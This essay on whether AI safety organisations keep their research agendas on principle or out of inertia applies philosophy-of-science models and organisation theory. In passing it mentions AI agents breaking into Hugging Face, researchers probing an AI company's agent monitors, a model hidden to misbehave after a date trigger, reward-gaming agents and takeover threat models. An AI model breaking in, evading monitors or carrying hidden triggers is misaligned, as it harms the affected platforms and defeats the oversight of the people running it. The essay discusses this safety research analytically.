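# Why AI safety organizations keep their research agendas: principled specialization or institutional inertia

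## The dispute and the organizations it concerns

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. A small number of nonprofits and the companies that build the most capable systems do much of this work. Several of these organizations have held much the same view of the danger for years, while AI advanced from programs that play board games to language models that carry out long tasks on their own. People in and around the field disagree about why. Some think each organization holds a considered view, and that the field gains when different groups pursue different views. Others think these organizations, like organizations in general, seldom change course whatever happens around them.

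In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even when they may be working against their users, sent its chief scientist to investigate. The other two investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* lists both their joint report and a three-week exercise in which one employee from each nonprofit probed the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents.

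The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older nonprofit, had the same facts as Redwood. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post for the first anniversary of the book of that name, listed the break-in among the signs of how far AI had come in a year. MIRI responds by campaigning for a worldwide halt, while Redwood works on better monitoring. The two groups have ranked the problems differently for years.

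### Four layers of a position

An organization's position has four parts that can change separately, which makes it hard to say whether the organization has "changed its mind". A *threat model* is an account of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including which system would cause it, by what route, and why nobody would stop it. A *theory of change* is the series of steps by which the organization expects its work to reduce the danger. A *research agenda* is the set of problems it works on and methods it uses over several years. A *method* is one technique within the agenda, such as a type of experiment or a style of proof.

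All four are unusually distinct at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that does theoretical research. "Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, and ARC expects current machine-learning techniques to produce severe misalignment if developers scale them up far enough. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, illustrated the kind of failure ARC worries about with a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A tester who samples the model's behavior at random will probably never see anything wrong.

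ARC's theory of change for this threat model depends on prediction. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in Shallow Review's map of the field, describes ARC's current target as predictions about a network's outputs that are certifiably at least as accurate as estimates from sampling. Developers could then use such predictions to train models with guarantees about their worst behavior. ARC's agenda is to find formal explanations of what neural networks compute, and its methods include experiments on very small language models. ARC could drop those experiments without changing its threat model, theory of change, or agenda.

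MIRI has made a much larger change of this sort. Alignment research was its main work for most of its history. In 2024 it announced that this research was going too slowly to succeed in time, and MIRI's *Research* now describes halting the development of increasingly general AI as the organization's focus and alignment as "a fairly small part" of its activities. Its agenda and theory of change have therefore changed, but its threat model has not. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligent system will very probably pursue goals, that those goals will very probably be the wrong ones, and that building such a system would therefore be lethal. In May 2026 MIRI (2026) again called catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. A critic who complains that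 MIRI never changes and a supporter who points to its willingness to start over may both be right, since the critic is looking at the threat model and the supporter at the agenda and theory of change.

### The organizations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, initially to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI's history, Yudkowsky realized within about three years that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute began working on it. Two teams, one for communications and one for governance, now carry out MIRI's work toward an international halt.

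Redwood Research was founded in 2021. EA Forum's *Redwood Research* describes the organization's field as applied alignment research, which means testing theorists' ideas on real models. Redwood is concerned with powerful AI systems that purposefully act against their developers and human institutions. Its best-known work is on "AI control", which develops procedures for supervising a model on the assumption that it may be trying to defeat them. Redwood also advises governments and AI companies.

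Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded ARC in 2021. METR began as an ARC project and later became independent, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a December 2025 article in Transformer, an online publication about AI. ARC has kept to theory since then. In 2026 its executive director returned to the post and wrote in *Returning to ARC* that the search for mechanistic explanations was "an ambitious bet" and would be the main task of the next six months.

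Google DeepMind began as DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. Its safety team works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Much of the team's early published work was about agents that satisfy the letter of an objective but defeat its purpose. Redwood now advises the company on the risks from misaligned agents. In late 2025, Google DeepMind pulled back from part of its work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how a network's internal parts produce its answers.

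OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its 2018 charter, it warned that the late stages of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions, and promised to stop competing with any careful rival that came close to building AGI first. It now builds some of the most capable models in the world, and part of its safety work is monitoring its own agents.

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. The company trains the Claude models and does safety research on them. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warned that a system more competent than human experts might pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and that rapid progress might disrupt society and set off races in which companies or states deploy untrustworthy systems. In April 2026, after its Mythos model proved able to hack at the level of a nation-state, Anthropic began Project Glasswing to try to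 prevent a cybersecurity crisis.

The six have common roots. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to their first major backer, as Transformer's *Book Review* notes, and Christiano came to ARC from OpenAI. But a nonprofit can organize itself entirely around one threat model, unlike a safety team inside a company. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's prepublication review of papers affected which projects people were willing to start. A stable agenda at a company may therefore reflect what the company allows as much as what the researchers believe.

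### The case for principled specialization

Principled specialization means keeping a research agenda because the organization still judges its threat model likely enough, or its own skills well enough suited, to justify the work. Nobody knows which threat model is correct. A group that has spent ten years on one of them understands it better than a newcomer would, and a modest shift in the evidence is not a good reason to discard that knowledge. If every group moved each year to whichever threat model then looked likeliest, nobody would work on the less likely dangers, and one of those might turn out to be the real one. This is the portfolio argument, the claim that a field does better when groups pursue different approaches than when they all pursue the one that looks most promising.

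As commercial models improve, AI companies hire more safety researchers to work on current products. This work is interesting and important, so attention shifts away from older theoretical questions even though nobody has shown that those questions were mistaken. An organization that keeps working on the older questions may be doing so on purpose, and the field will have people to call on if circumstances change again.

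Specialists need not think that their own threat is the only one. Shlegeris and Greenblatt both work mainly on misaligned AI. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (January 2026), Greenblatt put the chance of misaligned AI takeover at about 35 percent and the chance of any catastrophe, including takeover, at about 50 percent. Shlegeris considered several other dangers, including a small group seizing power, to be about as large a source of uncertainty about how well the future will go as misaligned AI takeover. Much of their disagreement with MIRI also comes from estimates like these. Someone who thinks takeover has a one in three chance can see a great deal of value in better monitoring, whereas MIRI regards extinction as the *default* result and has much less reason to value it.

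Anthropic's essay, a clear early statement of the portfolio idea, divides the possibilities into three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and the main risks are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than its makers, so nobody should build one. Anthropic aimed its research chiefly at the intermediate scenario, where it expected safety work to make the most difference, and promised to gather evidence and raise the alarm if the pessimistic scenario proved true.

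The essay is hard to use as a defense of specialists, however, because the portfolio it describes is within one organization. Anthropic contrasted itself with researchers who hold "a strong opinion on the nature of AI risks", and it said it had "little attachment" to its own plans, which it called short-term bets. By that standard, MIRI and ARC are doing the wrong thing. Defending them requires applying the portfolio argument to the whole field, which depends on the further premise that somebody (the funders, or the groups themselves) keeps the mix of agendas sensible.

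Some founders appear to reason that way. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, whose founders include cryptographers, presents its formal approach as a complement to existing work on evaluation, interpretability and control. That is a statement of intent and does not establish that the field's present mix of research is a good one.

### The case for institutional inertia

Institutional inertia means that an organization would keep its research agenda even if its evidence and opportunities no longer supported it. This does not require bad faith. An organization hires people who already find its founding view convincing. They acquire skills that are valuable mainly if the view is true, and they build reputations on it. Doubters leave or never apply, and donors give because they share the view. After ten years, everyone on staff finds the threat model obvious, though nobody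 decided to ignore a contrary result. The organization continues with its agenda even though the AI systems developed in the meantime look little like the ones its founders had in mind.

MIRI's finances show how this could work and why it is hard to prove. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported that 155 returning donors gave 62 percent of the fundraiser's total. Two later gifts, of $10 million and $2.9 million, helped to roughly triple the institute's reserves. An organization with loyal donors and several years of funding in reserve can ignore a good deal of criticism. But MIRI had not run a fundraiser since 2019, and by its own account its strategy had changed significantly in between, so the returning donors were not showing loyalty to the old agenda.

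Hardly anyone makes the charge of inertia in so many words. It comes up in passing, usually inside a complaint about something else:

- Transformer argued that AI safety researchers live, work and seek funding within so small a circle that they may mistake groupthink for truth. The article quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and put it down to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and of associated grantmakers.
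- McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 specialists and asked what mistakes the field had made. Insularity and a lack of independent thought were among the commoner answers, though there was no consensus. Many respondents criticized MIRI, and nobody from MIRI was available to reply.
- Shlegeris, on the Redwood podcast, described "a purity test thing" among rationalists, the online community from which much of the field grew: some of them act as though a serious person must worry mostly about AI takeover.

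These remarks describe social pressure, which could well keep a threat model in use after it is outdated. But some of them criticize herding, in which researchers move toward the same topics, rather than the failure to change that the inertia charge describes. Hendrycks objected to a rush into one area, and Transformer to research that gathers in a few clusters. None of these critics argues that a named organization would keep its agenda after the reasons for it had gone.

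### Why persistence alone decides nothing

Both explanations predict that organizations will keep their threat models for years, so the fact that they have barely favors either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a principled organization has an 80 percent chance of keeping its agenda for a decade and an inert one has a 90 percent chance. An observer who starts at even odds and learns that an organization kept its agenda for a decade should move to about 53 percent for inertia (0.9 divided by 1.7).

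Sincerity does not distinguish principled specialization from institutional inertia either. Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares, MIRI's president, stopped saving for retirement and thinks humanity probably has less than ten years left. Ten years without retirement contributions is good evidence that he believes this, but people who keep an agenda out of inertia are sincere too.

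Changing direction does not prove that an organization chooses its research on principle either. A group may drop an agenda because the evidence counted against it, because a funder lost interest, or because everyone else was changing direction.

Both explanations can be true of the same organization. A group might have excellent reasons for its threat model today, which would make its specialization principled, and still be inert in the sense that it would carry on even if it lost those reasons. The explanation may also differ between parts of an agenda. For example, staff who have thought hard about the threat model may keep an old method simply because it is the one they know.

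## When a field gains from groups that disagree

Most of the literature on the portfolio argument is about chemists, geologists and doctors. Since 1990, philosophers of science have used mathematical models to study how a community should divide its members among rival theories or methods, and whether researchers would divide that way on their own. One can use these models to estimate how much a field gains from a group that backs the less likely view, and when that gain disappears.

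### Forty researchers and two threat models

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemistry on an April morning in 1787, when the evidence gives the old phlogiston theory a probability of 0.51 and Lavoisier's new chemistry 0.49. At noon, an experiment reverses the two numbers. If every chemist follows the better-supported theory, they all switch as soon as they hear the result. Each chemist has acted reasonably, but Kitcher calls such a community badly run because, when the evidence is this close, some chemists should be working on each theory.

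How much a field gains from dividing researchers among methods depends on how quickly extra people on one method stop being useful. In Kitcher's simplest version, *n* researchers using a method find the answer with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited labor and *k* measures how quickly that probability approaches *p* as researchers are added.

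Suppose an AI safety field has forty researchers and two threat models, A and B. A is correct with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. If *n* researchers work on the correct one, they solve it with probability 1 − e^(−*n*/10), so ten people have a 63 percent chance, twenty have 86 percent and forty have 98 percent.

With everyone on A, the field succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.98, or about 0.69. The last twenty people to join A raised the chance of solving it only from 86 to 98 percent. On B, the same twenty would have raised the chance of solving that problem from nothing to 86 percent. The best division is the one at which an extra researcher would add equally much on either side:

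0.7 e^(−*n*/10) = 0.3 e^(−(40−*n*)/10)

Solving for *n* gives 20 + 5 ln(0.7/0.3), or about 24. With 24 researchers on A and 16 on B, the field succeeds with probability 0.88.

Now suppose new evidence raises A to 0.95. The same formula gives about 35 on A and 5 on B.

| Division of the forty | Success if A has probability 0.7 | Success if A has probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| All on A | 0.69 | 0.93 |
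| 24 on A, 16 on B | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 35 on A, 5 on B | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The division that was best at 0.7 is the worst of the three at 0.95. A field that kept it would do worse than one that had put everybody on A from the start. The model therefore supports dividing effort between A and B, provided the field revises the division as conditions change.

Small changes in the evidence matter much less. If A's probability rises from 0.7 to 0.75, the best number of researchers on A rises by about one, and a field that ignores the change loses roughly a tenth of a percentage point. By this standard, an organization that keeps its agenda after a modest shift in the evidence is doing nothing wrong. The best split also depends on the size of the field. Eight researchers facing the original odds should all work on A, because they are too few to use up the easy gains there. Forty should all work on A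 only once its probability passes about 98 percent.

One of Kitcher's simplifications fits threat models badly. His chemists want a single answer, so one success is enough, but two threats can both be real, and then the field has to solve both. If all forty researchers work on A, the field has no chance of solving both. An even split gives it a chance of about 0.75 (0.86 × 0.86), and the 24–16 split gives 0.73. People who worry about several dangers at once, as Shlegeris does, have a stronger reason to want researchers spread across problems than Kitcher's chemists had.

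Time pressure works the other way. Kitcher treated the choice between theories separately from the choice between methods, since a community that unites behind a false theory wastes its effort. Call the probabilities of the two theories *q*₁ and *q*₂. A community that unites behind the likelier one gains *u*₁ if it is true and loses *u*₁ if it is false. A community that divides gains a smaller amount, *u*₂, if the contest gets resolved, which happens with probability *p*. Dividing is better when

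*p* *u*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂) *u*₁

At 0.7 and 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.4*u*₁. At 0.95 and 0.05 it is 0.9*u*₁, so dividing is better only if the disagreement is almost certain to be resolved and reaching the truth late is worth almost as much as backing it from the start. Kitcher noted that the case for division weakens when immediate action is very valuable, as anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years should think it is.

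### Why anyone would work on the less likely threat

Researchers who pick the likelier threat all end up on A. Kitcher suggested that less noble motives might spread them out. Suppose there is a prize for solving the problem, and everyone in the successful group has an equal chance of winning it. A researcher on A may then have a better chance of winning by joining the smaller group on B. In the forty-researcher example, people stop switching when 32 are on A and 8 are on B, which gives the field a 0.84 probability of success. That is lower than under the best division but much higher than 0.69.

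Kitcher thought that perseverance, loyalty and personal investment could have the same effect. The geologist Alexander du Toit kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, even though geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. His persistence was arguably unreasonable given the evidence at the time, but geology benefited from it.

The field gains from the sixteen people working on B whether they have weighed the odds or have never reconsidered them. The portfolio argument therefore does not show that AI safety organizations are free of inertia, because a group can be useful even if it is inert.

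Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) applied similar reasoning to the priority rule, which gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens argued that the rule allocates researchers well when a second success adds little. Muldoon and Weisberg's *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011) explains that Strevens compared the rule with a scheme called Marge, in which researchers earn credit in proportion to what they add to their project's chance of success. Both schemes divide researchers between projects, but the priority rule sends more of them to the project with greater potential, which brings the division closer to the best one in Strevens's model.

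It is hard to see how the pursuit of credit could divide researchers among threat models. Kitcher's theorists want to be remembered as early champions of the winning theory. But no one would be left to credit those who correctly predicted extinction, and if someone prevents a catastrophe, little evidence remains that it was coming. In AI safety, conviction and funding have to play most of the role that credit plays in Strevens's model.

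Muldoon and Weisberg mainly wanted to attack Kitcher's and Strevens's models, which assume that every researcher knows what all the others are working on and that they all agree on each project's chances. Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 researchers choosing between an easier and a harder project under the Marge scheme. When all the researchers could see each other's choices, the simulation matched Strevens's results. They then shortened the distance over which researchers could see these choices. At about half the original distance, most researchers moved to the easier project, though the best division had a majority on the harder one. At less than a third, nobody worked on the harder project. A researcher who can see only a few colleagues on the easier project thinks it needs more help than it does.

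Disagreement about the odds did less damage, putting between 1 and 7 percent of researchers on the wrong project in the main runs and nearly 12 percent when the projects differed more in difficulty. With only fifty researchers, the error reversed, and about 17 percent went to the harder project when they should have been on the easier one. Muldoon and Weisberg still think it is often right to divide researchers among projects, but they doubt that self-interest reliably produces the right division, and they think the priority rule makes the crowding worse.

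Some of this criticism does not apply to AI safety. Muldoon and Weisberg grant that people in a very small field may know what everyone else is doing, and the specialist nonprofits are few enough to list from memory, though work inside companies is harder to see. But people in the field disagree greatly about the odds, as MIRI's and Greenblatt's estimates show. Muldoon and Weisberg argue that estimates like these can only be bets, since a research program either rests on sound assumptions or does not. The 0.7 in the example would then be one person's opinion, and the best split would depend on whose opinion was used.

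Disagreement also spreads researchers across problems without any prize. If 24 of the forty think A is likelier, 16 think B is, and each works on the danger they believe in, the resulting division is exactly the best one. MIRI and Redwood seem to have arrived at their different agendas in much this way. But the match in the example is luck, because sincere disagreement doesn't make the number of believers equal the number of researchers a problem needs.

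### Stubborn researchers and slow news

Kitcher's model describes a field at a single point in time. It leaves out what researchers learn as they work, including the possibility that a community reaches a wrong conclusion and then stops investigating.

Peptic ulcers are a well-known example from medicine. For decades doctors had two explanations for them, bacteria and excess acid. In 1954 Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and concluded that earlier sightings were contamination. Most researchers then dropped the bacterial explanation. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. About thirty years passed before Robin Warren and Barry Marshall persuaded the profession that this bacterium causes most ulcers. They shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2005.

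In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman published a model of how careful researchers can settle on the worse of two methods. Each simulated researcher starts without knowing the methods' success rates, always uses the one that currently looks better, and updates on the results. The true rates are nearly equal, at 0.5 and 0.499. Sometimes a run of bad luck makes the better method look worse. If everyone hears about it at once, they all abandon that method, and nobody produces the results that would reveal the mistake.

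Zollman found two ways to prevent this. The first was to limit communication. Researchers arranged in a ring, who heard only from their two neighbors, settled on the better method more often than when everyone heard everything. The second was to have researchers start with strong opinions that took a great deal of data to shift, in which case full communication worked best. Combining the two failed because stubborn researchers with little information were often still divided after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community benefits from *transient* diversity, which lasts long enough to give each option a fair trial and then ends.

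Zollman's stubborn researchers are a better model for a principled specialist than du Toit is. They count every result they hear of, including those from people who disagree with them, and enough data will always change their minds. An inert organization may look the same for years. Observers can tell the two apart only once the contrary evidence is strong, or if the organization says in advance what evidence would be enough to change its agenda.

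*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested, under other assumptions, the finding that a community can be more reliable when news travels slowly. It found that this holds only when learning is hard because the community is small, each round yields little data, and the two methods are almost equally good. Otherwise, a fully connected community is about as reliable and reaches agreement sooner. AI safety may well meet these conditions, since few groups work on each problem and evidence about systems that do not exist yet is scarce. But a community can seldom tell how close its methods are in merit, and it would need to know that before deciding to share less.

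The general lesson about transient diversity has held up better than the advice about networks. But Wu and O'Connor (2023) emphasize in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever keeps a community diverse can also delay its agreement on a theory that works. In the ulcer case, a few more stubborn believers in the bacterial theory would have helped in 1954, but stubborn belief in the acid theory prolonged the error after 1984.

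These results all come from simulations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes philosophers' models of this type as abstract and highly idealized, and contrasts them with sociologists' models, which tend to accompany empirical studies. Zollman's model shows how a field could settle too early, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

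### Exploring an unknown landscape

In the models of Kitcher, Strevens and Zollman, researchers choose from a short list of options. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models researchers who have no such list. They move around a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square represents one approach to a topic, and its height represents the importance of what that approach would reveal. The grid is flat except for two hills, and researchers learn a square's height only after someone has visited it. "Followers" prefer squares that others have already tried, while "mavericks" avoid them.

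Ten mavericks found both summits in 99 percent of runs, in 80 steps on average, while ten followers never found both. Four hundred followers explored 17 percent of the hills, and adding ten mavericks raised this to 28 percent. Weisberg and Muldoon inferred that mavericks help followers get unstuck. Since being a maverick presumably takes more resources, they thought the best community would have a few mavericks and many followers.

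The philosophers Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, later found that the program used "greater than or equal to" where the rule called for "greater than". As a result, a follower on the flat plain stepped back onto the square it had just left and kept moving between those two squares for the rest of the run. After they corrected the error, mavericks did not help followers. A hundred followers explored 23 percent of the hills on their own and 21 percent alongside fifty mavericks. The mixed group did better only because of what the mavericks found themselves.

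They also built a population that outperformed the mavericks, in which everyone followed the same rule of steering away from anyone whose approach came too close to their own. With a hundred researchers, half of these groups found both summits within 37 steps, compared with 54 for mavericks. On more rugged landscapes, where the value of one idea depends unpredictably on many others, copying a colleague's successful change no longer helped. Whether social learning helps depends on the shape of the landscape, which the people exploring it do not know.

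Alexander and colleagues concluded only that this model had failed to show the benefits of diversity, not that diversity is useless. In later landscape models with different rules of movement, there is an advantage to mixing explorers with people who work out the details. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2018), in *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded*, still ranked the original model among the most significant uses of such simulations in philosophy.

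The correction weakens the portfolio argument less than it might seem to. Alexander and colleagues distinguish between a community whose members work on different projects and one whose members choose projects in different ways. Weisberg and Muldoon were defending the second kind of variety. The portfolio argument for AI safety requires only the first, with different groups working on different dangers. The population that outperformed the mavericks had this kind of variety, because its members all chose projects in the same way but stayed apart from one another.

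### What the argument needs

The portfolio argument can justify a spread of agendas only if four conditions hold. Each extra person on one approach must add less than the last, the approaches must not all fail together, groups must share their results, and there must be some way to shift effort between approaches when the evidence changes.

The sixteenth person on B adds more than the fortieth on A because of diminishing returns, which are not guaranteed. Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass, where the first few people achieve little, the next few achieve a lot, and the last few again add little. If sixteen people are enough to get everything out of such a method, the 24–16 split gives both approaches their full chance of success. If it takes all forty, neither group is large enough, and the split succeeds with probability 0.56, compared with 0.70 for putting everyone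 on A.

If everyone is working on A and B needs a critical mass, a single researcher who moves to B will accomplish nothing there, so nobody moves. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory director who could move a whole staff at once. An organization with a founding threat model can do the same by putting a dozen people on an unpopular problem and keeping them there. But the staff will also stay on a problem they ought to leave.

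The example also assumes that whenever A is wrong, B is right. Suppose instead that half of B's 0.3 belongs to a danger nobody is working on, so that A is right with probability 0.7, B with 0.15, and neither with 0.15. The best split becomes 28–12, and its advantage over putting everyone on A falls from 0.19 to about 0.08. Agendas with different names can share a premise, such as that developers will have time to act on a warning, and if that premise is false, they all fail at once. Counting agendas therefore overstates how well a field has hedged. The six organizations with common roots described earlier may have made fewer than six independent bets.

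There may also be a threat model that no one has thought of. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) notes that new theories come out of the same labor that develops existing ones, and the point applies to threat models too. If all forty researchers are busy with A and B, nobody is looking for a third.

The model counts a success on B as a success for the whole field, but a solution to B helps the field only if the people building AI systems learn of it and use it. If half of B's solutions never reach them, B's effective probability falls to 0.15, and the advantage of the spread shrinks to the same 0.08. The field's publication records are the place to check whether results spread between AI safety groups. The results must also be right. Romero's *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that Kitcher's and Strevens's defense of the reward system assumes that findings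 replicate, though a system that rewards only the first finder discourages checking. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, add that credit depends on how news spreads through a community, which undercuts the claim that the priority rule rewards people fairly for their contributions.

This condition is in some tension with Zollman's finding that a field can benefit when results spread slowly, but the tension is easy to resolve for organizations that are already stubborn. In his model, researchers with strong opinions do best when they see everyone's results. A stubborn specialist group that also ignores its rivals' results has the combination that kept the model's communities divided to the end.

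Finally, some researchers have to switch theories as the evidence changes. If the forty researchers stay split 24 and 16 while the evidence for A climbs to 0.95, the field ends up worse off than if it had never diversified. There are reasons to expect too few to switch. *A Unified Model* recounts that the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf found that when a theory becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, a community can lock in to an inferior one, and how much a piece of evidence matters depends on how many people have already adopted the theory.

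However, a growing field can adjust through new recruits and new money, without moving the people already working on B. Suppose the field doubles to eighty people while A rises to 0.95. The best split is now about 55 on A and 25 on B. The original sixteen can all stay on B if 31 of the forty newcomers choose A and nine choose B. An organization that never changes its agenda therefore does very little harm while the field is growing. Once growth stops, the field can adjust only if existing groups change direction, shrink or close. If the field in the example had stayed at forty, eleven of the sixteen people on B would have to leave it.

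## What each explanation predicts

Whether eleven of the sixteen researchers on B would leave depends on why they were there. Some might leave as soon as they saw the evidence, some might have good reason to stay longer, and some might never leave. We can't tell which are which until the evidence changes.

### Why organizations are slow to change

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organizations keep features from the period when their type was first founded. *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (1986), a reprint of that work, uses the example of urban construction, where specialized craftsmen and subcontractors work under contract to the customer. European cities developed this arrangement before the industrial revolution. Stinchcombe thought it had lasted partly because it suits the problems of building and partly because of tradition and vested interest,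 which are roughly the two explanations in dispute in AI safety.

If the founding period also fixed research agendas, organizations of the same age should have similar ones. ARC, Redwood and Anthropic all date from 2021, yet their agendas have little in common. However, Stinchcombe was writing about how organizations are structured, so a shared founding year may influence their structure rather than their agendas.

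Michael Hannan and John Freeman developed the best-known theory of inertia. According to Stanford GSB (2002), the business school where Hannan taught, he doubted the usual assumption that organizations change easily, because it made their frequent failures hard to explain. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) described and tested the theory's 1984 version in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*. According to the theory, people value organizations that reliably deliver what they promise and can account for how they use their resources. Eastern Airlines, for example, guaranteed every shuttle passenger a seat, and in June 1961 it provided an extra aircraft for one person. Such reliability depends on formal goals and standard routines, but staff come to have an interest in those routines, which makes the organization hard to change.

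Hannan and Freeman thought that selection tends to favor organizations that change slowly. Reorganizing makes an organization less reliable for a time, and supporters may leave before it recovers. Organizations that reorganize often are therefore more likely to fail.

The theory distinguishes core features from peripheral ones. The core features are an organization's stated goals, its forms of authority, its main technology (including its members' skills), and the clients it serves and draws resources from. An AI safety nonprofit's threat model belongs with its stated goals, and donors give because they share it, so the theory predicts that it will be among the last things to change. Principled specialization also predicts this, because a disappointing experiment usually counts against a method long before it counts against a view of the danger.

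Hannan and Freeman called inertia high when an organization reorganizes much more slowly than its surroundings change. By that definition, almost every organization concerned with AI has high inertia, since few things change as fast as AI. Attributing a research agenda to institutional inertia is a narrower claim, because it also means the organization would keep the agenda even without good reasons.

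Kelly and Amburgey tested the theory on American airlines between 1962 and 1985. They studied four types of change that broadened or narrowed an airline's range of business. After the government deregulated the industry in 1978, three of the four became less likely, and two were still less likely after controlling for each airline's earlier changes. Older airlines were slower to make two of the four changes, as the theory predicts, but none of the four made an airline more likely to fail. Two earlier studies, of voluntary organizations and day care centers in Toronto, had found that older organizations were more likely to change, so age alone is a poor sign of inertia.

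Kelly and Amburgey treated their result on deregulation as evidence against inertia theory, which they took to predict more change after a shock. They suggested that airlines put their resources into flying and stopped diversifying because deregulation had made flying a better opportunity. Carrying on in this way can look like inertia in the everyday sense of the word. They also did not measure other responses, such as hub-and-spoke routes and frequent-flyer programs. Someone who looks only at an AI safety group's threat model could likewise miss other ways the group has responded.

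They also found that airlines tended to repeat whichever type of change they had made before, so an organization that has repeatedly changed direction can be acting out of habit too.

### Belief, skill and habit

People keep working on an agenda for at least three reasons. One is *belief*, meaning they still think the threat model is likely enough to justify the work. Another is *skill*, meaning they may now think another agenda is more valuable, but switching would waste expertise they could not replace in time. A third is *habit*, meaning they continue even though neither of the other reasons applies. Belief and skill are forms of principled specialization, and habit is institutional inertia.

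Skill can justify staying with an agenda that is clearly second best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher does one unit of good per year on the present agenda and could do 1.5 on a rival one, but would need two unproductive years to learn it. If the work can make a difference for another *T* years, switching is better when

1.5(*T* − 2) > *T*

which means that *T* must be more than six. A researcher who expects dangerous AI in five years should stay put. A student who would need two years to learn either agenda should choose the rival. The researcher can consistently give the student that advice, and an organization in this position can keep its senior staff where they are while hiring for something else.

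From outside, principled specialization is easy to mistake for inertia, because in both cases people continue work that they no longer consider the best available. They may even give the same reason, such as "We have put ten years into this." That is a bad argument if they mean that the ten years must not go to waste, but a good one if they mean that nobody else can do the work as well. Organization theory also blurs the difference, since Hannan and Freeman include members' skills among the features that keep an organization from changing.

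Inertia can also be mistaken for specialization, because any group with a long history can cite its expertise. But skill justifies staying only under certain conditions. If retraining takes two years and the rival agenda becomes three times as valuable as the present one, switching is better whenever more than three years remain, so a researcher with five years left should move. Someone who stays because of skill should be able to say roughly how much better the alternative would have to be to justify switching. Outsiders can also measure how much researchers lose by switching, as studies of scientists in other fields have done. A funder could test the explanation by paying for the two years of retraining. People who had stayed because of skill would tend to accept, while people who had stayed out of habit would find another reason to decline.

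### Lasting differences and the pull of the past

Economists faced a similar problem in explaining why people who were unemployed in the past are more likely to be unemployed in the future. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) separates two explanations. Under *true state dependence*, unemployment itself changes people's prospects, for instance by depriving them of experience, so an otherwise identical person who had kept a job would do better later. Under *spurious state dependence*, people differ in lasting, unmeasured ways that cause both the earlier and the later unemployment, so the past predicts the future without affecting it.

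The right policy depends on which explanation is correct. If unemployment causes more unemployment, a short-term jobs program can do lasting good. Otherwise, the benefit ends with the program. *Teenage Unemployment* (1979) asked in its subtitle whether early joblessness leaves "permanent scars or temporary blemishes". Young men with poor early employment records also had comparatively poor records later, as both explanations predict.

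Heckman illustrated the difference with urns of red and black balls. Each person repeatedly draws a ball from their own urn and puts it back, and a red ball means the event happens. In one version, the urns hold different mixtures that never change. In another, all the urns start with the same mixture, but each red draw adds more red balls.

A red ball means that an organization keeps its agenda for another year, and a black ball means that it changes it. Suppose that in the first version each organization's urn has a fixed share of red balls, and that these shares are spread evenly from none to all. In the second version, every urn starts with one red and one black ball and gains a red ball after each red draw. After nine years without a change, the chance of a tenth is 10/11, or 91 percent, in both versions. They differ only after an organization draws black. If the tenth draw is black,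 the chance of red on the eleventh falls to 10/12, or 83 percent, in the first version, because the black draw is evidence that the organization's urn has a lower share of red. In the second version it stays at 91 percent, because a black draw leaves the urn unchanged. On these assumptions, an unbroken record of any length is no evidence about which version is right.

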